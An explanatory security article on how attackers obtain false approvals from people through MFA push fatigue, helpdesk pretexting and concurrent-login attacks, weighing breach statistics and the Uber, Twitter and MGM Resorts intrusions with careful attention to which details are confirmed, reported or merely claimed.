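# Push-notification fatigue and helpdesk pretexting as attacks on human approvers

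## What an approver is asked, and three ways to obtain a false approval

Many computer systems will not let someone in, or carry out a dangerous command, until a person called the *approver* agrees. For example, an employee taps "approve" on a phone to finish a login, or a manager signs off the release of a secret file. An attacker who cannot break the system's cryptography may still succeed by obtaining this approval falsely. One common method is *push fatigue*, also called MFA fatigue, push bombing or prompt bombing, which means sending approval requests to someone's phone repeatedly until they accept one. Another is *helpdesk pretexting*, which means posing as an employee to get support staff to reset a password or register a new device. It is a form of *pretexting*, which means deceiving someone in a live exchange using an invented identity and reason.

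### One login, from password to approval

An engineer working from home logs in to her company's internal systems with a username and password. A well-run server stores only a scrambled version of the password, so it scrambles what she typed in the same way and compares the two. A match shows that the person logging in knows the password, but it is weak evidence of who that person is. According to Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's yearly study of security incidents, criminals posted more than 2.8 billion passwords, scrambled or plain, on their forums in 2024.

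So the company also asks for a second factor, usually proof that she has a particular device with her. Requiring both factors is called multi-factor authentication, or MFA. The device, app or key that supplies the proof is an *authenticator*. Some authenticators display a six-digit code for her to type in. Hers uses a *push prompt*, a notification on her registered phone that asks her to approve or deny the request.

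The server sends a message to the phone on record for her account, and the app shows a question with yes and no buttons. If she approves, the app signs its reply with a secret key stored on the phone, and the server checks the signature. Her browser then receives a session token, a string of characters it sends with each later request so she doesn't have to log in again for hours or days.

In the simplest version of push approval, nothing technical ties the phone to the browser. The signature proves that the user's phone sent the answer, but not who typed the password or where. If a stranger in another country types it, her phone shows the same question, and her approval sends a session token to the stranger's browser. The only link between the phone and the browser is her knowledge of whether she has just tried to sign in.

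*Enrolment* registers an authenticator, here the employee's phone, to a person's account. On her first day, she scanned a code with the app, the phone generated its secret key, and the server stored the matching public key under her name. The server accepts later approvals from any phone enrolled to her account as hers, even if someone else enrolled it.

When a phone breaks or is lost, helpdesk staff can set a new password, remove the old phone and let the caller enrol another. This is hard to do safely because the caller has just lost the usual means of proving who they are. A helpdesk agent who agrees to such a request is also an approver. If the caller is an impostor, the agent gives away more than one login, because the impostor can use the new phone to approve every later prompt.

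Most of what the engineer does after logging in needs nobody's approval. A careful organisation requires a second person to approve *privileged actions*, which are operations that can do serious or irreversible harm. Examples are changing administrator rights and exporting the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make up the model; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it). The engineer files a request that includes what she wants to do and why. A colleague, logged in with his own password and phone, reads it and approves or refuses, and the system acts on his answer.

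### "Is this you?" and "should this happen?"

Her push prompt and his approval screen call for different kinds of judgement, though they may look much alike. The prompt amounts to "is this you?", which she can answer from memory without knowing about anyone else. If she is not logging in, the right answer is no, and if she says no by mistake, she only has to try again. An unexpected prompt is also a warning, because on most systems it appears only after someone has entered the correct password. The warning is slightly unreliable in practice, because a mail program renewing an expired session can set off a prompt that she did not knowingly start, and a person who has seen a few of those learns to approve them.

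Her colleague has to answer "should this happen?", which he cannot do from memory. He must judge whether the request really comes from her and, if it does, whether her reason is good enough. He also has to trust that the command the system will run matches the description on his screen. He can't treat surprise as a warning sign, since other people's requests always arrive unannounced. Refusing is also harder for him, because it holds up the work and may annoy someone he likes.

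The helpdesk agent is in the colleague's position, although the task sounds like the engineer's. The agent has to decide whether somebody else, a caller they have probably never met, owns the account.

Designers sometimes check the requester's identity when they need a decision on the request itself. For example, a company may guard an export of model weights by sending the requester a new push prompt. A yes then confirms, at best, that the engineer is holding her phone, and nobody has considered whether the export should go ahead. Asking a second person to approve is only as reliable as that person's login, because an intruder who is logged in as the colleague can approve in his name.

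### Tire the approver, deceive the approver, or replace the approver

In the simplest attack, the request is described accurately enough, but the approver consents out of habit or annoyance. An engineer's phone tells her that someone is signing in. She isn't signing in herself, but she taps "approve" because it is the twentieth prompt since midnight, or because she approves one every morning and has stopped reading them. The attacker usually needs a valid username and password to trigger the prompt. (Some systems send it before asking for a password, for instance to help users who have forgotten theirs, so a username may be enough.) Attackers can also buy access to company networks from criminal brokers, whose typical asking price was about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The attacker needs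 nothing else, not even a conversation, so a script can try this on hundreds of people. Someone who approves privileged actions can make the same mistake while clearing a long queue of routine requests that includes a malicious one, though the attacker then needs an account that is allowed to file requests.

Deception works on an approver who is paying attention but believes something false. In its 2025 edition, Verizon describes callers who claim to work for the victim's phone company and ask the victim to approve a login or read out a security code. Some pose as fraud investigators, report a suspicious order of new phones, and then walk the alarmed customer through a password reset. The 2026 edition describes attackers who sign employees up for floods of junk mail, then write to them on Microsoft Teams as the helpdesk and offer to fix the problem if they share control of their computers.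 The employees know they are granting remote access, but they believe they are granting it to the helpdesk. Verizon points out that such attacks are hard to detect because they often use tools the organisation has approved.

What an attacker needs beforehand depends on the approval they want. To send a push prompt, they still need a password, though they may obtain it during the same call. To get remote control of a desktop, they need a way to reach the employee and a believable story. To get the engineer's colleague to approve a privileged action, they must be able to file a request under a credible name, persuade someone else to file it, or alter what the colleague sees.

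Taking over the approver's account removes the real approver from the process. Helpdesk pretexting does this directly, by persuading a helpdesk agent to reset the password and enrol the attacker's phone, which then receives the prompts. The account's owner sees no request and may notice only that her own login has stopped working. Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes groups that target helpdesks to get past MFA, and in *M-Trends 2026* names one that the firm tracks as UNC3944 (Kutscher, 2026). The caller may not need the existing password, only enough personal details to satisfy the agent, and such details circulate widely. Among the stolen databases that Verizon examined for its 2025 report, 39% contained phone numbers and 22% contained government-issued identity numbers.

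Malware can achieve a similar result without any conversation by copying a session token from the browser, which gives the attacker a login the owner has already approved. In one security provider's records of Microsoft 365 accounts, also in the 2025 edition, token theft was the most common method of bypassing MFA, at 31% of attempts.

Real intrusions combine these methods. An attacker who calls the helpdesk deceives one approver, the agent, in order to take over another. Callers deceived employees at Twitter in 2020, push fatigue was used in the 2022 intrusion at Uber, and attackers reportedly got into MGM Resorts in 2023 through a helpdesk call. It still helps designers of an approval process to identify which of the three has happened to each approver, because clearer wording on the prompt may help someone who is tired or misled but won't help someone whose prompts now go to another phone.

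### How often attackers get in this way

Two annual reports give the best picture of the scale of these attacks. Mandiant's covers the break-ins its own staff investigated in 2025. Verizon's pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. The figure for prompt bombing comes from DomainTools (2025), a summary of Verizon's 2025 report by an internet-intelligence company that contributed data to it.

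| Source | Category | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Exploited software flaws | 32% | Mandiant's intrusions, 2025 |
| Kutscher | Voice phishing | 11% | Same |
| Kutscher | Email phishing | 6% | Same |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Exploited software flaws | 31% | 20,023 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025, without employees' errors and misuse |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Phishing | 16% | Same |
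| Verizon, 2026 edition | Pretexting | 6% | Same |
| DomainTools, on Verizon's 2025 edition | Prompt bombing | 14% | 3,208 social-engineering incidents, November 2023 to October 2024 |

Mandiant's 11% and Verizon's 6% measure different categories. Mandiant's figure is for voice phishing, which is deception by telephone. CyberScoop's *The phone call is the new phishing email* (2026) makes clear that this includes calls to ordinary employees as well as to helpdesks, so the 11% is not a measure of helpdesk pretexting. Verizon classes one-way messages as phishing, and phone calls and email or text exchanges in which the attacker replies as pretexting. Verizon's category is broader but has the smaller share, which suggests that the two organisations are looking at different mixes of cases.

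The two percentages also have different bases. CyberScoop describes the 11% as a share of all incidents Mandiant investigated. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes it as a share of investigations in which a route of entry could be identified, which is the more likely reading for a ranking of entry routes. If so, the share of all investigations with an established voice-phishing entry is lower than 11%. Verizon's summary describes its 6% as a share of "all breaches", but the underlying chart excludes breaches that employees caused by mistake or by abusing their access. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data to an outsider is confirmed.

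Both reports classify a break-in by how it began, but one that runs from a phone call to a reset password to a login could fit more than one category. Verizon counts the first step that investigators can establish. It added pretexting to its list of entry routes only in 2026, and that change alone lowered the share for abuse of stolen credentials from 16% to 13%. Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches. Some helpdesk calls may well be among that 39%, in cases where investigators found the login but never learned of the call. The 11% and 6% can't be meaningfully added because the same intrusion can appear in both organisations' data.

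The 14% for prompt bombing is a share of a much smaller group. It represents about 450 incidents, or roughly 2% of the 22,052 that Verizon analysed for that edition. An incident, unlike a breach, need not involve confirmed loss of data. Verizon also ties the number to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns that sent prompts to targets around the world, so it is poor evidence of what an ordinary company should expect in a typical year.

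The two sources differ on the trend. CyberScoop reports that Mandiant saw email phishing fall from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. Verizon's phishing share was 16% in both of its last two editions. Its 2026 edition is inconsistent on pretexting. One passage describes pretexting's share as unchanged from the previous year, within statistical error, and another describes a substantial increase. The evidence for a surge in deception by phone therefore comes mainly from Mandiant's clients.

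In Mandiant's investigations of cloud systems, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23%, while exploited flaws accounted for 6%, according to SecurityWeek (2026). A company that rents most of its software as online services therefore has more reason to worry about its helpdesk than the overall ranking implies.

Verizon's data leave out failed attacks, such as prompts that employees denied or callers whom the helpdesk turned away, so none of these percentages is the probability that an attack will occur or succeed.

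## How the Uber, Twitter and MGM intrusions worked

Statistics on how intrusions begin don't cover what happened next. The best evidence of that comes from the few cases that companies, courts and reporters have discussed in public, and the intrusions at Uber, Twitter and MGM Resorts are among the best known. Some of the most repeated details come from the intruders, who wanted to impress an audience or collect a ransom, so this section labels each step by its source. A step is *confirmed* if the company or a public authority has stated it, *reported* if it rests on journalists, outside researchers or another company, and *claimed* if it comes only from the attackers, even if a newspaper has printed it.

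### Uber, September 2022

The attacker began with an outside contractor's working password, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022), a set of notices posted between 15 and 19 September. Uber confirms that the attacker got into the contractor's account, but considers it only likely that malware on the contractor's personal device exposed the password and that the attacker then bought it on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data.

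The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. At first the contractor did not approve, which kept the attacker out, but eventually the contractor accepted a request. Uber confirms this sequence but does not say how many prompts were sent, what time of day they arrived or why the contractor accepted one.

In a better-known version of events, the contractor accepted a notification because the attacker also wrote to them on WhatsApp, posing as Uber IT staff. InfoQ (2022), a software-news site, traces the story to Corben Leo, a security researcher who contacted the hacker. The hacker told Leo he had persuaded the contractor that the notifications would stop only if they accepted one, and Lawrence Abrams published this at Bleeping Computer, a security-news site. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* relies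 on a screenshot of a chat between the hacker and a security expert, and adds that the contractor gave in after an hour of pestering. In The Irish Times' *Uber investigating breach of its computer systems* (2022), the person claiming responsibility describes texting an Uber worker while posing as corporate IT.

All these accounts originate with the hacker, so they do not corroborate one another. Uber's notices do not mention the WhatsApp message. The message looks better established than it is partly because of articles such as Dark Reading's *Uber: Lapsus$ Targeted External Contractor With MFA Bombing Attack*, which mentions it in the middle of a summary of Uber's statement, so readers would naturally attribute it to Uber.

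The story is plausible all the same. Uber attributed the attack to someone affiliated with Lapsus$, a loose extortion group with several teenage members. A panel of US officials and industry experts studied that group and others like it in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). They found that such attackers flooded employees with prompts, sometimes late at night, and in a few cases also posed as helpdesk staff in chat messages and urged people to approve. So the technique was in use in these circles at about the right time, though that is no evidence about this particular contractor. (The same groups also paid some employees to approve prompts. Nothing in Uber's account points to bribery.)

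People who design approval prompts need to know whether the contractor also received a message from a supposed colleague explaining the notifications. If there was no message, the contractor gave in to repeated notifications, and a limit on them might have stopped the attack. If there was one, the contractor was deceived as well as tired, and a single prompt with a good explanation might have been enough to get approval.

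When the contractor accepted the login request, the attacker was able to log in as the contractor. Press accounts add that this gave him access to Uber's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that remote staff use to reach internal systems. InfoQ says the attacker got his own device authorised for Uber's internal network. If that means he enrolled the device as an authenticator, he could have approved his own later logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists this kind of enrolment among the groups' methods for keeping access, but Uber does not mention it.

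Uber confirms that the attacker went on to access several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions in a number of tools, including Slack (the company's chat system) and G-Suite (Google's office software). Uber doesn't explain how he got from one account to the others.

Graham Cluley's *Uber's hacker irritated his way into its network, stole internal documents* reports the hacker's account, in which he scanned the network and found a PowerShell script, a small program that automates administrative work, with login credentials written into it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lists privileged credentials in a PowerShell script, on a badly configured shared drive, as one of the finds that helped these groups. This listing doesn't amount to official confirmation, because the Board's footnote for it cites a blog post about the Uber breach by CyberArk, a security company,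 and the Board explains in its methodology that it used industry blogs and press coverage alongside interviews. The script is therefore treated here as reported, since Uber's notices don't mention it.

If the script did exist, the attacker needed no one's approval to get from the contractor's account to the wider network. Anyone who finds an administrator's password in a file can use it, unless that login also requires a second factor.

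The attacker then posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel saying that he was a hacker and that Uber had suffered a data breach. He also changed Uber's OpenDNS settings, which direct employees' browsers to websites, so that some internal sites showed a graphic image. Uber says its existing monitoring identified the problem quickly. Employees told reporters that the Slack message arrived shortly before Slack went offline, according to The Irish Times, so it is unclear how much the monitoring had found before he posted it.

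He downloaded some internal Slack messages and took or viewed information from a tool that the finance team uses for invoices. He also reached Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws. Such reports could guide further attacks, but Uber says it had already fixed every flaw he could have read about. It found no changes to its code and no sign that he had reached the public-facing systems, users' accounts, or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories. Uber reported these interim findings four days after the breach. Prosecutors later put the damage at nearly $3 million (Insurance Journal, 2023).

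In response, Uber blocked affected accounts or reset their passwords, replaced the keys to many internal services, froze changes to its code and made employees log in again. It also promised more monitoring and stronger MFA policies. Its notice did not specify the policies, so it is unclear whether Uber adopted number matching, in which the user types a number shown on the login screen.

In August 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager, had hacked Uber, the financial company Revolut and the games developer Rockstar, all in September 2022 while he was on police bail. The Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025) explains that a judge had found him unfit to plead, so the jury decided only whether he had done the acts, and its findings were not a criminal conviction. He received a hospital order with restrictions on his release. In September 2025 the appeal judges agreed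 that the jury should not have heard about his earlier convictions, but they upheld the findings because the rest of the evidence was very strong.

Insurance Journal calls the September attacks a solo spree, but the charges alleged that Kurtaj acted with others. The appeal judges did not need to decide how anyone obtained the contractor's approval, and their judgment does not mention prompts or WhatsApp. Graham Cluley reported that the hacker had said he was 18, but according to the judgment Kurtaj was 16 or 17 throughout the period of the charges, which is a small reason to be careful with the hacker's story.

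### Twitter, July 2020

Twitter's attackers do not appear to have needed a password at the start, because they phoned employees and got them to type in theirs. New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated because the attackers had taken over the Twitter accounts of cryptocurrency companies it regulates. It concluded that the attackers had apparently researched employees' titles and basic duties to impersonate the IT department better, according to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*. The callers may have learned more during the conversations.

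One or more of the attackers phoned several Twitter employees, claimed to be from the IT helpdesk, and offered to fix a VPN problem they said the employee had reported. This guess would often be right, because Twitter's staff had moved to working from home during the pandemic and VPN trouble was common. This was helpdesk pretexting in reverse, with the attackers posing as the helpdesk instead of calling it.

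Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud-monitoring team, but at least one employee believed the caller. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, which quotes the regulator's findings at length, says it is unclear what the team did with the reports.

The callers directed employees to a website that looked identical to Twitter's VPN login page and had a similar address. This was a *relay attack*, in which the attacker passes whatever a victim types or approves on a fake site to the real site in real time. As an employee typed a username and password, the attackers entered them on Twitter's real page, which accepted the password and sent the employee a genuine notification asking for the second factor. The regulator found that some employees approved these requests. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020)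 had already described attackers "getting through our two-factor protections", without explaining how.

An employee who had typed her password into what looked like the VPN page a few seconds earlier had every reason to expect a prompt, unlike the Uber contractor. She could have thought carefully about the notification and still wrongly approved it. Her mistake was trusting a page with the wrong web address, which the notification did not check.

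The first employee whose account the attackers compromised had no access to the tools that Twitter's support staff use to manage customers' accounts. The attackers used that employee's login to read Twitter's internal websites, including pages that explained how to get into other applications. Twitter confirms that they used what they learned about its processes to target additional employees who did have access to the tools. It does not describe this second approach separately, so it is unclear whether the attackers told the VPN story again.

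The attackers used those employees' credentials to start password resets on customers' accounts, then logged in as the customers and posted, so a strong password gave no protection. Twitter does not mention requiring a second employee to approve a reset. The regulator was surprised at how easily outsiders had reached tools "allowing them to take over any Twitter user's account", as quoted in CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*.

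According to Twitter's final count, the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. An earlier notice put the downloads at up to eight. The 36 included one elected official in the Netherlands. CyberScoop reports that more than 100 high-profile accounts were compromised and used to promote bitcoin. This seems inconsistent with Twitter's count of 45, and the larger figure probably reflects the number targeted. The account holders included Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. The tweets promised to double any bitcoin sent, and people sent about $118,000. Twitter also believes the attackers may have tried to sell some usernames.

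To stop the attack, Twitter prevented many accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Afterwards it sharply reduced employees' access to its internal tools, even though this would temporarily slow its responses to support requests and reports of abusive tweets. It also sped up existing security projects, worked on detecting improper access to its systems and continued its company-wide phishing exercises. Twitter deliberately withheld technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it replaced the kind of second factor that the attackers had got past. Reducing access to the tools addressed the second stage of the attack, because fewer employees had credentials that would let an attacker use them.

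The regulator also criticised Twitter for having no chief information security officer at the time and for failing to strengthen its defences when staff began working from home. Twitter later appointed Rinki Seth, a former IBM executive, to the post. The regulator called for government oversight of large social media companies, modelled on the rules for important financial institutions.

Before Twitter explained the phone calls, members of the online forum OGUsers had told reporters that someone known as "Kirk" was the source of the access to Twitter's tools. Engadget's *Twitter pins its July 15th breach on a phone spear phishing attack* calls the forum a gray market. It was unclear how Kirk had got in, so it seemed possible that an employee might have helped. The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly done so. By the time it published its findings in autumn 2020, police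 had arrested a Florida teenager as the alleged leader.

### MGM Resorts, September 2023

MGM Resorts, the casino and hotel company, is the usual example of helpdesk pretexting, but the public evidence for the helpdesk call is weaker than the evidence for the central facts of the Uber and Twitter cases. In the popular version, an attacker found an employee's details on LinkedIn, called the helpdesk posing as that employee and obtained a working login. If that version is right, the attacker started with little more than personal information, and the approver they deceived was a helpdesk agent.

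MGM has not confirmed this in its main disclosures. On 12 September it announced only a cybersecurity issue affecting some of its systems, according to Security Management's *Bringing Down the House*. In a filing with the US securities regulator the following month, MGM Resorts (2023) described the losses and the stolen data in some detail but did not explain how the attackers got in. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023), addressed to customers, does not explain it either. These documents do not establish whether there was a call, what the agent heard or checked, or whose credentials changed.

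The attackers' own statements do not settle how the MGM intrusion worked. A person claiming to represent the group described its methods to the *Financial Times* over Telegram. ALPHV, a ransomware gang also known as BlackCat, then posted a statement on its site to "set the record straight". Cyber Daily compared the two accounts and warned about trusting criminals. The news site DataBreaches published ALPHV's text in *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (2023). The site asked the gang for clarification, got no reply, and described the LinkedIn story as "unconfirmed and possibly refuted".

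The better evidence that somebody was deceived comes from Okta, which manages employee logins for thousands of organisations. Okta had already disclosed a social-engineering campaign in which attackers gained privileged access to its customers' systems. It later confirmed that MGM was one of those customers, according to TechTarget's *MGM faces $100M loss from ransomware attack*. Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, was also affected. This makes deception a well-supported explanation for the MGM intrusion. But Okta was describing a campaign against many companies, and its confirmation does not verify the LinkedIn research or any particular conversation with MGM's helpdesk.

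The account of what the attackers did inside MGM's network comes from ALPHV. The gang claimed to have been "lurking" on MGM's Okta Agent servers, which connect a company's internal user directory to Okta's online service, and to have collected passwords there as people used them. It said these were passwords it could not crack from scrambled copies taken from the directory. *MGM Resorts ESXi servers allegedly encrypted in ransomware attack*, from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), records the gang's further claims that it held super administrator rights in MGM's Okta system and global administrator rights in the company's account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

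If that is true, the attackers no longer needed to persuade anyone, because an administrator with those rights can reset other people's passwords and authenticators and so take over the account of almost any approver in the company. Okta confirmed that attackers in the campaign obtained privileged access, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish the details.

MGM and ALPHV agree that MGM shut down some of its own systems. MGM Resorts says it did so promptly after detecting the intrusion, to protect customers' information, and that the shutdown disrupted some of its properties. ALPHV called the decision hasty and said it had deployed no ransomware before MGM acted. It claimed that it waited a day, couldn't get MGM to negotiate, and then attacked more than 100 hypervisors on 11 September. A hypervisor runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, so disabling one can stop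 many services. MGM's filing does not mention encrypted servers. ALPHV was trying to extort money from MGM and had an interest in blaming it for the disruption, so the gang's account of who was responsible deserves little trust.

It is also slightly unclear who the attackers were. Hackers connected to a group called Scattered Spider claimed the attack first and then worked with ALPHV, according to The Record's *MGM Resorts says cyberattack cost $100 million*. The caller and the later extortionist may therefore have been different people, and ALPHV's spokesman may not have known exactly how the first stage went.

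After the MGM intrusion, slot machines, restaurant systems and room keys did not work for days. MGM estimated that the disruption would reduce earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and rent at its Las Vegas and regional properties by about $100 million. It had also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. It expected its insurance to cover the costs, though it had not yet determined their full extent. Its rooms were 88% full that September, down from 93% a year earlier.

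The quarterly results were consistent with a loss on that scale. CoStar's *MGM Resorts achieves regional rate revenue records despite cyberattack setback* reported that revenue at the Las Vegas properties fell by $195 million from the year before, and that their earnings on a similar measure fell by 16% to $714 million. That is a drop of about $136 million. Las Vegas revenue had been flat in July and August, so the fall came in September. These results exclude the regional properties and do not separate the attack from other causes.

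The attackers also took personal information about people who had done business with MGM before March 2019. It included names, contact details, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers, and for a limited number of customers, Social Security or passport numbers. MGM says it determined around 29 September that the theft had happened on 11 September. It does not believe the attackers obtained customers' passwords, bank details or card numbers. The Record reported that MGM left the number of people affected blank in a notice to Maine regulators.

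It was unclear at the time whether MGM had received a ransom demand or paid one. Caesars reportedly paid about half of a $30 million demand after its own breach.

MGM offered affected customers two years of credit monitoring. Its chief executive, William Hornbuckle, said the company had rebuilt and strengthened parts of its IT systems, and its customer notice refers to "additional safeguards". Neither statement covers the rules its helpdesk follows before resetting a login. Changing those rules would matter most if the popular account of the intrusion is correct.

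The six-year prison sentence given to Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, on 17 November 2026 was not for the attack on MGM. A federal judge in California sentenced him for his part in a scheme that sent phishing text messages to companies' employees and stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. According to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026), his plea agreement covers conduct from September 2021 to April 2023, a period that ended five months before the MGM attack. The victims it describes include entertainment, telecoms, technology and cryptocurrency companies, but it does not mention casinos or hotels.

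### The three cases side by side

| | Uber, 2022 | Twitter, 2020 | MGM Resorts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker held | A contractor's password (confirmed) | Employees' titles and duties (confirmed, as apparent) | An employee's details from LinkedIn (reported) |
| Whom they contacted | The contractor, by prompts (confirmed) and WhatsApp (claimed) | Several employees, by phone (confirmed) | A helpdesk agent, by phone (reported) |
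| What that person saw | Repeated login requests they had not started (confirmed) | A fake VPN page, then a genuine second-factor request (confirmed) | Not established |
| What the approval gave | A login as the contractor (confirmed) | A login without the account-management tools (confirmed) | Privileged access (reported by Okta for the campaign as a whole) |
| How access widened | Through other employees' accounts (confirmed), perhaps using credentials in a script (reported) | Internal web pages helped them target staff with the tools (confirmed) | Captured passwords and administrator rights (claimed) |
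| Damage | Nearly $3 million (prosecutors' figure); internal messages and invoice data (confirmed) | 45 accounts used to tweet; about $118,000 in bitcoin (confirmed) | About $100 million in earnings; customers' personal data (confirmed) |

The money figures measure different things, so they don't show which attack was the most skilled or severe. Twitter's figure is what the public lost to the fraud, MGM's is the company's own lost earnings, and Uber's is a prosecution estimate of damage to the company. Security experts told CyberScoop that an attacker with the same access to Twitter's tools could have done far more harm by moving financial markets or spreading political disinformation.

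At both Uber and Twitter, the first person to approve a login lacked the access needed to do most of the later damage. The intruders used that ordinary login to find better credentials or people with more access. Reserving the strongest login checks for administrators would therefore have left the first step of both attacks open, though it might have stopped them later.

The approval prompt also gave people a different chance to notice the attack in each case. Uber's contractor received several prompts and refused all but the last. At Twitter, the employee was expecting a prompt when it arrived, so the clearest warning was the unexpected phone call beforehand, and some colleagues reported such calls. If the popular account of MGM is right, the employee the caller impersonated never received a prompt to refuse.

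## How often people approve requests they should refuse

Uber's contractor approved a prompt only after receiving several, and some of Twitter's employees approved one because they were expecting it. These cases show that people make this mistake, but not how often. The *acceptance rate* is the share of illegitimate requests that people approve. Published rates for plain approve-or-deny prompts range from about 1% to about 99%. Much of the difference depends on whether the person was already trying to log in when the prompt arrived.

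### Prompts that nobody was expecting

The lowest figure comes from Microsoft. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Alex Weinert (2022), then the company's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. He counted a request as simple if a person can answer it without looking at the login screen, so the figure covers phone calls and text messages as well as push prompts.

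He attributed the 1% figure to "our studies" but published no study design or sample size. Readers can't tell who the users were, whether Microsoft sent them test prompts or watched real attacks, or how it counted people who never looked at their phones. Microsoft is well placed to measure this, and the figure may be accurate, but outsiders can't estimate its margin of error.

Duo, Cisco's login service, has better-documented numbers. *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, an article from Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, reports that Duo catalogued 15,000 push attacks on organisations around the world between June 2023 and May 2024, and that users accepted 5% of them. Each attack may have included many prompts, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 1%. Prompts failed most often because nobody answered them before they expired, so the low acceptance rate is partly due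 to people being away from their phones, as well as to good judgement.

Fraudulent prompts cause many break-ins even at a 5% success rate. In the first quarter of 2024, 25% of the incidents that Talos's response team handled had a user's acceptance of a fraudulent prompt as their underlying cause. The two percentages are compatible because Duo's catalogue includes failed attacks, whereas companies call in a response team when an attack has made some progress.

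Ignoring a prompt keeps the attacker out for the moment, but the attacker still has the password, and some evidence suggests that many people don't change it. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) reports that only about 20% of participants who received a notice of a malicious login to their account changed their password. Those notices did not ask for approval, so the result is indirect evidence about push prompts.

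### Prompts that arrive during a login

An attacker can avoid surprising the target by logging in at almost the same time as the target. In this *concurrent-login attack*, the target's phone shows two or more prompts that look alike, and the target may approve the wrong one. In 2021, Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues tested a version they called HIENA ("human-indistinguishable notification attack") in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*.

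Twenty people took part, most of them aged 25 to 34 and all with a degree or working towards one. Seventeen had used some form of two-factor login, but only five of those had used push prompts. Each participant sat at a desktop computer with an Android phone, imagined that both were their own, and logged in 32 times in about 20 minutes to an account created for the study.

The researchers told participants they were studying how people behave with push prompts and did not mention attacks. They explained what the prompts were for, advised participants to check the login details before answering, and told them they could deny or ignore anything that looked wrong. The participants' task was to log in successfully.

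Half of each participant's 32 logins were normal and produced one prompt each. The other half were attacks and produced three prompts each, with the participant's own at the bottom of the list and two from the attacker above it. In eight of the attacks, the attacker's prompts showed a different location and internet address from the participant's. In the other eight, the researchers spoofed these details so that all three prompts matched. An attack succeeded if the participant approved either of the attacker's prompts. The researchers also added fake Twitter and Gmail notifications to half the attacks as clutter, but this made no significant difference.

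Participants completed 98.4% of the normal logins. Attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time when the details differed and 98.7% of the time when they matched, or about 83% overall. The overall rate is the least useful of these numbers because it depends on the researchers' decision to spoof the details in half of the attacks.

When the details in the attack prompts matched those in genuine ones, people approved both about equally often. Reading the prompts carefully could not have helped, because the only clue was that there were too many of them. Nineteen of the 20 participants noticed the extra prompts, but only four suspected malicious activity. Seven thought the login system had produced the extra prompts, and eight did not know why they had received them.

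When the details differed, a careful reader could have caught the attack, so the 68% figure is a better measure of how often people miss a visible warning. The misses don't seem to come from blind tapping, because participants took longer to respond in the attacks than in normal logins, an average of 14.0 seconds compared with 10.7.

The laboratory setting may have raised or lowered the rate. Participants faced no consequences for approving a bad prompt, and logging in 32 times in a row may have made them careless. But half of their logins were under attack, far more than anyone meets in ordinary life, and this could have made them more suspicious. Each attack also gave them two chances to make the mistake, so the rate for a single prompt would probably be lower than 68%.

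Microsoft's 1% is compatible with the HIENA study's result because the two numbers describe different situations. Someone who gets a prompt while cooking dinner only has to remember that they aren't logging in. The participants in the HIENA study were logging in every time, so remembering that gave them a reason to approve. To refuse correctly, they had to compare a location and an internet address on the phone with their own, which many people don't know. Jubur and colleagues expected that an attacker who tries at a random moment would usually fail.

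Attackers have some control over which situation applies. Many people log in when they start work, and Duo's records of attacks in the United States show a large peak between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time. An attacker can also telephone, pose as technical support and ask the target to log in as a test. Twitter's attackers achieved the same effect with a fake login page. A designer who relies on the 1% figure is assuming that attackers won't do any of this.

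A follow-up experiment tested whether people notice that a prompt is for the wrong service. In *Breaking Mobile Notification-based Authentication with Concurrent Attacks Outside of Mobile Devices*, Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena (2023) considered malware on the user's computer that blocks the user's login and starts a login to another service. The phone then shows a single prompt when the user expects one, and only the service's name and logo are wrong.

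Twenty graduate students familiar with push prompts each logged in 30 times, and nine of each student's logins produced a prompt for the wrong service. With plain approve-or-deny prompts, they approved 34 of the 60 wrong-service prompts, or 57%. The approval rate across all three designs in the study was 82%, partly because it was 92% for compare-and-confirm, in which the person checks that the phone and the login screen show the same code. The students also denied 11% of the genuine plain prompts, so some of their correct refusals may have been due to general caution or mistakes.

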